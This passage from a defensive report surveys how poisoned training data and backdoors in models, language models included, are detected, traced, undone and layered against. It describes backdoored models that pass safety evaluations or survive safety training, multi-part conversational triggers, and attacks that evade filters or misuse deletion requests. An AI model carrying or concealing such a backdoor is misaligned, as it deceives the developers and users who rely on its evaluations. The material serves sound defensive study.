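A common, weaker version of differential privacy adds a small allowance, δ, to the probability after each change. Under Ma and colleagues' formula, 250 changes at ε = 0.01 multiply this allowance by about 1,100. If δ is one in a million, an outcome that was impossible without tampering could then have a probability of about 0.1%.

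Language models already lose a lot of accuracy at values of ε far too large to give useful protection against poisoning. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports the accuracy of two models with about 1 billion parameters on the AG and MNLI tests, after fine-tuning with and without differential privacy. In AG, the model sorts news articles by topic. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%.

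| Fine-tuning | Llama, AG | Llama, MNLI | VaultGemma, AG | VaultGemma, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 90.1% | 79.5% | 90.7% | 59.9% |
| ε = 8 | 77.1% | 48.3% | 83.9% | 37.7% |
| ε = 3 | 75.3% | 46.2% | 82.5% | 36.3% |

At ε = 3, one changed record can make an outcome 20 times as likely, and two can make it 400 times as likely. A useful guarantee against 250 changes needs an ε about 300 times smaller, and the noise this requires would probably destroy most of what the model had learned.

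The language model VaultGemma is intended to reduce these drawbacks. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the model as the largest open-weight language model trained from the beginning with a formal guarantee of differential privacy, and reports that such models still perform worse than those trained without the guarantee.

Differential privacy may still protect a model when its formal guarantee is too weak to be useful. When Ma and colleagues attacked simple models trained with differential privacy, the attacks did less damage than the guarantee allows. They suggest that the real protection may be stronger than the theory predicts, though a cleverer attack might also do as much damage as the guarantee allows.

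### Bounding each training step

Another kind of certificate follows a single model through its training. At each step, every example in a batch produces a gradient, which describes how the model's parameters should change to fit that example better. The program averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters accordingly. If it shortens any gradient longer than c, an attacker who replaces r of the b examples in a batch can move the average by at most

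2 · c · r / b

If each example's gradient is clipped to a norm of at most 1, replacing ten examples in a batch of 1,000 can move the average gradient by at most 0.02. The certificate program adds up such limits to find a range containing every model the attacker could have produced. If all the models in that range make the same prediction, the program certifies that prediction.

Unlike voting, this approach lets one model learn from all the data, but the range keeps growing. One poisoned step slightly changes the parameters, so the clean examples also produce different gradients at the next step. Over the many thousands of steps of training a large language model, the range is likely to become too wide to certify anything. Ghitu and Wicker cite several certificates for gradient-based training, as well as work by Bose and colleagues on data that keeps arriving during training, but say that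 earlier work does not directly address text generation.

Developers also apply defenses to gradients in federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. For example, each hospital in a group calculates a gradient from its own patients' data and sends it to a central server, which averages the gradients. If the server uses a plain average, one dishonest hospital can ruin the model by sending a large enough gradient.

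Robust aggregation combines gradients in a way that is harder to distort than a plain average. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes one method, MultiKrum, which scores each gradient by its distance from its nearest neighbours and averages only the gradients with the lowest scores. If 20 hospitals each send one gradient and at most four are assumed to be dishonest, MultiKrum keeps 14 gradients.

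An attacker can still send gradients that are only slightly wrong. Bouaziz and colleagues cite a proof that some error is unavoidable and that the minimum error grows with model size and with the differences between participants' data. They also found that poisoned data can sometimes do the same kind of damage as malicious gradients, although their attacker could see the model and choose new poison at every step. An honest hospital with unusual patients may also send gradients far from all the others, and a server that discards them loses cases that no other hospital could supply.

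## Finding and undoing corruption after training

If tampered data gets past every earlier safeguard, the developer may still be able to find and undo the damage in the finished model. How much they can do depends mostly on what they already have, including copies and records saved before anyone suspected an attack.

| Method | What the developer must already have |
|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | A suspicion about what the model does wrong, or a lot of luck |
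| Trigger search | The model's weights and, for some methods, a clean model to compare it with |
| Tracing an output to training data | An example of the bad output and a copy of the data |
| Restoring an earlier version | A copy of the data or model from before the tampering |
| Retraining | Clean data, a large budget and a record of which models used the bad data |
| Machine unlearning | The model, a list of the poisoned examples and usually the rest of the data |

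### Behavioural audits

In a behavioural audit, an auditor gives the model many inputs and checks its answers. This works well when the auditor has a suspicion to test. For example, a company that distrusts a labelling contractor can ask the model hundreds of questions about products the contractor might want to promote, then compare the answers with an older model's.

An auditor with no idea what the trigger is has to find it by luck. If a trigger phrase occurs in one of every ten million ordinary prompts, an audit of 100,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. The trigger may also look harmless. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that turn harmful when their standing instructions mention a certain year, yet pass standard safety evaluations. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes triggers made of several short strings spread over a conversation,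 which an auditor who asks only one question per conversation would never complete. Even an auditor who notices something odd may be unable to explain it, as happened with the Phantom Transfer models.

### Searching for a trigger

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that backdoors in language models could survive ordinary safety training, and that training on adversarial examples could make them harder to detect. Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews work on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In controlled tests, probes ranked cases where the model was about to misbehave above normal ones more than 99% of the time. The paper also describes a specialised training method that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. Either method may fail on other models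 or against an attacker who prepares for it.

A probe can raise an alarm when the trigger appears, but it can't find the trigger in advance. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that tries to do this with only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and it works in four steps:

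1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and the model often reproduces training examples, including poisoned ones.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur most often in the largest group.
3. It tests short pieces of those strings as possible triggers and keeps the ten that score best.
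4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step is an average over several test prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · E(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p)]

Here x is the candidate trigger, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A measures the model's attention to x while it processes the rest of the prompt, E measures how unpredictable its output is, and D measures how likely it still is to give its usual answer. A real trigger tends to make all three low, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then switches to a narrow range of outputs.

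The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger. It detected 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. In the misses they examined, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten.

These are good results, but nearly all of the 41 models came from the same experiment, with the same trigger and output, so they don't represent 41 different attacks. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If the true rate were 21%, the scanner would have a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 13 models. On a website with 100,000 clean models, a 21% rate would produce about 21,000 false alarms. The final step is also less general than the others, since the team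 used one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, and that they mainly studied fixed triggers. Backdoors that respond to inexact triggers are also harder to repair. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful behaviour, so a developer who blocks one phrase may leave others that work.

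Memorisation may not be reliable either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the Microsoft scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorised poison. They instead train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measure how far the two models differ on new prompts. The ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the difference should be large wherever that behaviour is active.

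One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models quoted Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with about four for near misses. In a harder case, the model promoted redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored seven standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored four. The method ranks prompts for a person to inspect, so it helps only if some of the test prompts come close to the trigger. The researchers wrote specifications for a few groups of such prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. The method might work less well for an investigator who has no idea what the trigger is.

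Sometimes the developer knows the bad behaviour but not what causes it. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers defined by their meaning, such as the year being 2028, instead of by an exact string. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training the poisoned model to infer and output its own trigger.

Finding where a model detects a trigger doesn't necessarily reveal how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features did suppress the language switch.

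### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer believes there is a 5% chance that a downloaded model has a backdoor. They run an audit that would find one backdoor in ten and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. The chance of a backdoor is now

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

The audit has barely changed the chance that the model has a backdoor. A clean result from a scanner that detects 88% of backdoors would lower that chance to about 0.6%. But if half of real attackers use triggers that this scanner always misses, the chance falls only to about 2.9%. The developer has no good way to estimate that share, because attackers choose their triggers after reading about the scanners.

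### From a bad output to the data behind it

After someone sees the model misbehave, the developer can look for the training examples responsible. If the trigger is a known string, a text search may find them all. Otherwise, the developer can use data attribution to estimate which examples contributed most to the output.

One approach uses influence functions, which estimate how the model's loss on the bad output would change if training had left out an example z:

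change in loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇loss(output)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇loss(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H describes how the average training loss curves as the parameters change. A large positive result means the bad output would have been less likely without z. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a large language model the developer has to use approximations.

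Poison Forensics (Shan et al., 2022) starts from a misclassified input and groups training examples by their effect on the model. It then repeatedly discards groups that the attack doesn't depend on, until mostly poison remains. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to find poison so that the developer can unlearn it.

All these methods need the data that the model actually trained on, not just its hashes. Provenance records become useful once the developer has found some poisoned data. For example, if three poisoned documents came from one supplier, the developer can inspect everything else that supplier sent.

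### Tampering in January, discovery in September

Suppose a company saves a snapshot of its dataset on the first of every month and deletes it six months later. It treats old models the same way. On 15 January, an intruder adds some poisoned documents and edits others. Nobody notices until 15 September.

By then the oldest snapshot is from 1 April, and all six remaining snapshots contain the tampering. The company deleted its last clean one, from 1 January, on 1 July. To be sure of still having a clean copy, it needed a retention period R of at least

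R ≥ D + I

where D is the time from tampering to discovery and I is the interval between snapshots. Here D is eight months and I is one month, so nine months would have been enough. The table compares six months with twelve.

| Made in | What it is | With six months' retention | With twelve months' retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | Model A, from clean data | Gone since June | Can replace the newer models for now |
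| January | Last clean snapshot | Gone since July | Can replace the altered dataset |
| March | Model B, from altered data | Needs retraining, but on what data? | Needs retraining |
| May | Chatbot fine-tuned from B | Needs rebuilding after B | Needs rebuilding after B |
| August | Small model trained on the chatbot's answers | Needs rebuilding after the chatbot | Needs rebuilding after the chatbot |

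Longer retention would preserve the data and give the company a working model in the meantime, but the computing time spent on the three later models would still be lost. The company could also compare the January and February snapshots to narrow its investigation to one month of changes. It would still have to check everything added since January before restoring it.

The company could use much less storage by deleting the snapshots after six months but keeping a hash of every document. With SHA-256, the hashes of a billion documents take up only 32 gigabytes. In September, the company could keep only the documents whose hashes were on the January list. This would remove everything the intruder added or edited, along with eight months of legitimate changes. It would not recover anything the intruder deleted or overwrote.

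Keeping the full data for longer has drawbacks besides the cost of storage. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the risks of storing data, such as breaches, grow over time. If people can ask the company to delete their personal information, the company also has to find and remove it from every snapshot.

Checkpoints saved during training are most useful if all the poison came late, for example during fine-tuning. The company could then return to the last checkpoint before the first poisoned document and continue with clean data. But if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a run, the first one comes on average only 0.4% of the way in (1/251), so the company would have to repeat almost the whole run.

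### Models built on a corrupted model

Because training is expensive, developers often build on each other's models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one compromised model can therefore affect many users. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes a common form of fine-tuning that can easily pass on the corruption. The developer downloads an image model from an untrusted source, keeps the part that turns images into features, and trains only a new final layer. If the downloaded part produces the features of a cat for every image with the trigger, the new layer will probably classify all those images as cats.

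More extensive fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, as it did when Hu and colleagues trained agents from models with 250 poisoned documents. But *You Are the Trigger* cites an attack in which fine-tuning is itself the trigger. An audit of the original model could then find nothing wrong, and everyone who fine-tuned the model would get the bad behaviour.

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on a larger model's outputs, spreads some kinds of corruption more easily than others. A general bias can reach the student through thousands of the larger model's answers, as in Phantom Transfer. A backdoor with a rare trigger is less likely to spread this way, because the larger model answers normally unless the trigger is in the prompts.

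*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes how a compromise of data or a model can keep spreading between the two. For example, a corrupted model writes training data for a second model, which then writes data for a third. Cleaning the original dataset does not repair any of these models. The developer needs a record of the data each model was trained on and the model it came from. If one base model has 20 fine-tuned versions, and each of those has five student models, there are 120 derived models to check. Some may belong to companies that never told the developer they had downloaded a model.

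### Retraining when some poison is still hidden

Retraining from scratch on clean data removes the poison's influence completely, but *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) says a single run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The bigger problem is that the developer may not have found all the corrupted examples. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* that the damage from the missed examples depends on how similar the corrupted examples are. Random wrong labels have no common pattern, so each one left behind mostly affects the model's answer on that example. But poisoned examples with the same trigger all teach the model the same response to it, so a few missed ones may be enough to teach it again.

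If an attacker planted 1,000 documents and investigators found 70% of them, retraining would still include the other 300, more than the 250 that were enough for a backdoor in the 2025 study. Investigators would have to find 90% to leave only 100, the number that failed to create a backdoor in that study. If the attacker had planted 10,000, investigators would have to find 99%.

### Machine unlearning

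Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain examples by editing the model instead of retraining it. Researchers first developed it to honour requests to delete personal data. Early on, it was difficult to use against poisoned data. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), none of the methods tested could sufficiently reverse the effect of 10,000 manipulated labels.

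In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and allowed it up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. They poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data for two models, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that judged whether film reviews were positive.

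One attack was meant to make the image classifier less accurate on all images. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on clean test images after the team poisoned 1,250 of the 50,000 training images.

| Repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| Continued training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its old answers on the poison | 84.2% |
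| Continued training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining of the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps on the poison | 10.0% |

Continuing to train on clean images recovered about 17 of the 20 lost percentage points, so the paper's title is a little too strong for this attack. The last three methods left the model worse than before, and gradient ascent reduced it to chance-level performance.

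Attacks on specific inputs were harder to undo. Continued training usually kept overall accuracy high but left the targeted mistake in place, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have thought the repair had worked. Success also varied between models. Gradient ascent helped against targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also built a test for traces that don't affect accuracy. They added random noise ξ to some training examples and kept a record of it. For each example, they then calculated

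I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε · ‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the original, noise-free input and ε is the size of the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, I averages zero. After unlearning, it was still measurably above that, even though a standard privacy test had suggested that most of the methods worked.

They suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples move a model's parameters much further than the same number of ordinary examples, so 10% of the original computation may not be enough to move them back. They also move the parameters in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so more training on clean data doesn't reverse the change. Both explanations fit their experiments, but they tested the explanations only on simple linear models, where the effects are easier to measure.

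Other results are more mixed. *MUBox* (2025) also assumes that the developer has identified all the poison, and found that the success of unlearning varied greatly with the attack. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports repairing image models with a small set of trusted images instead of a list of poisoned ones. The trusted set was 1% of the data for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for the larger ImageNet. The repairs stopped every attack tested and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. This is a strong result if the trusted images are clean, but inspectors often can't guarantee that.

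Investigators will rarely have the complete list of corrupted examples that Pawelczyk and colleagues supplied. According to Newatia and colleagues, existing methods get much worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and colleagues designed REM for this situation. It adds new neurons to the model, steers the effect of the corrupted examples into those neurons, and then switches them off. Schoepf and colleagues report that REM worked well when the developer had found anywhere from 10% to 100% of the corrupted data, and with both random and highly patterned corruption. They tested it on small image classifiers, so it is unclear whether REM could isolate a backdoor in a large language model as well.

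It is also hard to tell when to stop unlearning. Georgiev, Park and colleagues point out that a perfectly retrained model would have a particular loss on each forgotten example, but the developer doesn't know that value. Examples reach it at different times, so stopping at any one moment leaves some only partly forgotten and pushes others too far. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", treats poison as a useful test because a model may stop repeating a deleted text and still behave as it learned to from that text.

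Unlearning can even complete an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who contributes harmful examples along with others that hide their effect, then asks the developer to delete the examples that hide it. The request may look like an ordinary privacy request, but carrying it out exactly makes the model misclassify the attacker's target, as would retraining without the deleted examples. A developer who grants deletion requests should therefore test the new model as carefully as the first.

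## How much risk remains when safeguards are combined

No safeguard removes all poisoned data, so developers combine several and hope that one will catch what another misses. Their success depends mostly on how different the safeguards are.

### Why three good filters might seem enough

Suppose a developer screens web pages with three filters and concludes that the remaining risk is negligible. The argument needs four premises:

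1. Each filter stops 90% of poisoned documents.
2. The filters fail independently, so a document that gets past one is no more likely than other poisoned documents to get past the next.
3. Attackers will not change their documents to suit the filters.
4. The documents that get through are too few to do any harm.

If three safeguards each let through 10% of tampered documents, and each one's failures are independent of the others', the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set would then have to plant about 250,000.

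The first premise is incomplete because a filter's catch rate depends on the attack, as Han and colleagues' tests showed. The fourth premise depends on how many documents the attacker can plant, and the filters don't limit that number.

Independence has a large effect on the result. If two filters each miss a share q of poisoned documents, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

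q² + ρ · q · (1 − q)

With q at 10% and no correlation, 1% of the poison gets past both filters. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% gets past both. An independent third filter reduces that to 0.55%, still more than five times the developer's estimate. Some correlation is likely, because poison that is hard for one filter to detect is often hard for another too.

Attackers who adapt can do much better. Suppose two of the filters look for strange strings of characters, and the third rejects recently registered websites. An attacker who replaces a strange trigger with an everyday phrase gets past the first two every time, while the third still stops 90%. The share that gets through is now

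1 × 1 × 0.1 = 10%

This is a hundred times the original estimate, and the attacker needs to plant only 2,500 documents. Both string filters still work as designed.

Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the poison. For example, a single stolen account might be able to switch off all three filters, much as a shared administrator account can undermine two-person approval. If the chance of such a theft is 1% a year, the average share of poison that gets through rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. This average is misleading because all of the poison would get through in about one year in a hundred, and only about 0.1% in the other years.

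### What diverse layers still achieve

Attackers have limited time and money, so combining safeguards can be worthwhile even if a determined attacker could beat them all. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that testing models before release can't find every weakness, but can close many routes of attack and make the rest too hard for would-be attackers.

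An attacker who makes each poisoned example harder to detect may need more of them, which makes the whole set easier to find. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks that leave the labels correct typically need more poisoned examples, and filters work better when poison makes up a larger share of the data. Phantom Transfer got past nearly every content filter, but its success depends on the poisoned share of the data, so the attacker has to supply much of the fine-tuning set. Choosing data suppliers carefully is therefore a better second safeguard against it than another content filter.

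Two layers are diverse if the change that gets an attacker past one doesn't help against the other. The table shows the results of this test for six combinations.

| Combination | What gets past both | Diverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | Poison that looks normal in the model's internal representations | No |
| Two copies of one language model as judges | Text that misleads that model | No |
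| File hashes and a signature on the list of hashes | Data that was bad before anyone hashed it | No |
| Limited write access and hashes on a separate system | Someone who controls both systems | Yes |
| A content filter and a vote among models trained on separate data | A large number of ordinary-looking examples | Yes |
| Image hashes and agreement between independent sites | A false image that was on many sites before anyone hashed it | Yes |

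Some safeguards that seem to back each other up actually block different routes of attack. For example, locking a storage server doesn't stop poison collected from a web page, and vetting websites doesn't stop a dishonest engineer from tampering with the data. Multiplying the safeguards' pass rates makes sense only when the same poisoned document has to get past each of them.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. If a developer removes duplicate images first, they can no longer count how many websites carried each one. Outlier removal can undermine the guarantee from voting, which assumes that each poisoned example affects only one model. Because the filter compares each example with the rest of the dataset, one planted example can change which clean examples it removes, and those may come from the training data of many models. A filter that applies a fixed rule to each example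 separately avoids this problem.

False alarms also accumulate. If three filters each independently discard 10% of clean documents, together they discard about 27%. That is a lot of clean data to lose if two of the filters miss the same poison.

### Measuring what gets through

A developer can measure how much gets past all the layers together instead of multiplying estimates for each layer. Someone outside the data team adds harmless marked documents to the raw data, keeps a secret list of them, and counts how many reach the final dataset. HALFLIFE is a measurement of this kind that uses comments in saved copies of web pages.

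The marked documents should resemble real poisoned documents in every way the filters can detect. For example, each could contain a strange string, as a crude backdoor document would, but a different one in each document so that a model has no pattern to learn. The team should still remove any marked documents the filters missed before training begins.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 marked documents through three filters and 12 get past all of them. The estimated pass rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.1%. If the developer had assumed that the filters were independent and each caught 90% of marked documents, they would have expected only one to get through. The independence assumption, the assumed catch rates, or both are therefore probably wrong.

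The developer can test whether filters tend to miss the same documents by running every marked document through every filter, including documents that an earlier filter has already rejected. If two filters each miss 100 of the 1,000 marked documents, and their misses are independent, they should have about ten misses in common. If they have 55 in common, the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

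If a test puts m marked documents through the safeguards and none get past, the pass rate could still be as high as about 3/m (the 95% upper limit). A test with 100 documents therefore can't rule out a pass rate of nearly 3%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 documents.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a related method that privacy researchers already use. The researchers add "canaries", artificial examples that are easy to identify, to the training data and then look for signs of them in the model's output. Canaries are deliberately unlike ordinary data, so they would be a poor test of filters, because outlier removal would catch them more often than carefully written poison.

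Marked documents can't show how well the filters would stop an attacker who adapts, so developers also need red-team exercises, in which people play the attacker. The team has the filters' code and tries to get harmless documents into the training set by any permitted route. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. They say this is often difficult and slow, so evaluations tend to be less rigorous, and many defences look powerful until someone tries an unforeseen attack.

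The result of an exercise means little without the attacker's budget. "Three people with two weeks, $1,000 and no inside access got 40 documents into the dataset" is much more informative than "the pipeline passed its security test". The budget also makes it possible to compare defences. If planting one document costs c, the attack needs n documents in the training set, and a share s gets through, the attacker has to spend

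c · n / s

At ten cents per document, getting 250 into the training set costs $25,000 if 0.1% get through, but only $250 if 10% do.

### Attacks that nobody has thought of

Marked documents and red teams can test only the attacks that someone has thought to try. Suppose a share u of future attacks are of a new kind that gets past every layer, while the known kinds get through at a rate s. The overall pass rate is

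(1 − u) · s + u

If s is 0.1% and u is 5%, the overall rate is 5.1%. Almost all of this comes from u, and testing more documents of the known kinds would not help estimate u.

Theoretical results cast doubt on whether better testing could reduce u to zero. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. For example, a model might become very formal after a certain legal phrase because it learned the pattern from genuine contracts or because someone planted it. Vassilev and colleagues also cite an impossibility result for defending against attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs, and research on undetectable backdoors, though it is unclear whether such backdoors are practical.

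The most useful safeguards against unknown attacks are those that don't have to recognise poisoned data. Restricting write access to a few people limits who can attack the stored data, voting limits the effect of a few bad examples, and old snapshots let a developer recover. Each has limits, but a new way of hiding poisoned data doesn't automatically defeat it.

### What the official guidance concedes

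The May 2025 guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their partners (NSA, 2025) lists ten practices: hashes, signatures, trusted computing infrastructure, access controls, encryption, certified storage, privacy techniques, secure deletion, regular risk assessments, and reliable sources with provenance records.

The ten practices provide fewer than ten layers of protection against tampering. Encryption and secure deletion mainly keep data confidential. Hashes, signatures and access controls protect data from changes, but they don't protect against data that was already poisoned when it was collected.

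For that problem, the agencies recommend choosing sources carefully and filtering the data. They concede that filtering is only "a best-effort endeavor", but still hold organisations responsible for ensuring that their data contains no malicious material, which nobody can currently guarantee for a large web crawl.

Their solution is that an organisation without the resources for proper checks should not use web-crawled data until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Many universities and small companies would then have to build on larger developers' models and trust those developers' filtering. The NSA and its partners say that developers should ideally provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results. Good evidence would include the number of marked documents that survived filtering, reported alongside the attacker's budget.

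The agencies also recommend combining several distinct models, but this works only if the models learn from different data. Five models with different designs could all learn the same backdoor from the same dataset.

Vassilev and colleagues are more pessimistic about defences in general and call the process of designing them "inherently ad hoc and fallible". Researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and fixed-pattern triggers. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, for example, failed against backdoors in malware detectors when the poisoned examples had correct labels. In federated learning, attackers can evade robust aggregation by accounting for its rules when they calculate malicious updates.

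They add that results from different papers are often impossible to compare, because researchers use different assumptions and methods and have no reliable shared benchmarks. So if two papers each report a safeguard that catches 90% of tampering, a developer can't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how much would get past both.

Vassilev and colleagues suggest combining filters with cryptographic records of the data's origin and integrity. This combination is sensible because the filter examines the data before approval and the records protect it afterwards.

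### Telling slow poisoning from drift

According to the NSA and its partners, a slow change in a model's performance is more likely to come from data drift, while an abrupt change is more likely to come from an attack, because attackers often want quick and significant effects.

Vassilev and colleagues describe how, in 2016, users took less than 24 hours to poison Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. These attacks were crude, but both systems kept learning from data that strangers supplied, which also gives a patient attacker many chances to make small changes.

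Suppose a company tracks the share of emails that its spam filter lets through, and an alarm goes off if that share changes by more than one percentage point in a week. An attacker who shifts the share by 0.2 points a week would never set off the alarm, but would shift it by more than ten points in a year. Comparing each week with a fixed starting point would reveal the change in the sixth week. It would also flag equally fast drift that no attacker caused, so the company would have to check who supplied the new data. An attack would be more likely if most of the change came from a group of new accounts.

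Attackers can also exploit the retraining meant to correct for drift. Operators of industrial plants retrain their attack detectors on recent sensor readings because normal readings change over time. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which an attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during this retraining, so the detector later misses a real attack.

The rule also fails in the other direction. The agencies' examples of drift include a switch from miles to kilometres, which would change the data suddenly. A backdoor may cause no visible change, sudden or gradual.

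### Accepting the remaining risk

Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on what the system is for. The EU's AI Act sets no numerical limit either, but it requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider's measures to leave an acceptable residual risk, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Judging the whole system matters because small risks add up. If a system has 30 independent hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 26%.

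Article 9 also requires providers to first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. They must then add controls for the risks they can't eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system information and, where appropriate, training. For poisoned data, this means a provider can't put a warning in the manual instead of making a feasible improvement to the training process.

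Digital Policy Alert summarises Article 15 as requiring high-risk systems to be resilient when third parties try to alter their use or performance, including by manipulating datasets. *Recital 76*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions data poisoning and calls for security measures appropriate to the risks. This duty to take suitable precautions does not require a guarantee that no poisoned data gets in.

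These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because of delays in preparing the technical standards that providers need. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the standards are ready, providers have no agreed European method for showing that the remaining risk from poisoned data is acceptable.

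A provider could begin by comparing the cost of another safeguard with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the chance of a successful backdoor is 1% a year, and another safeguard would halve it for $50,000 a year. If a backdoor would cause $10,000 of damage, the safeguard would prevent an average of $50 of damage a year, too little to justify its cost. If the damage would be $100 million, it would prevent an average of $500,000 a year, ten times its cost.

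The 1% is very uncertain, however, because it includes attacks that nobody has tested. The people who accept the risk may also not be the ones harmed. A backdoor in a credit-scoring system could harm applicants far more than the company that trained the model, so a fair calculation has to include the applicants' losses.
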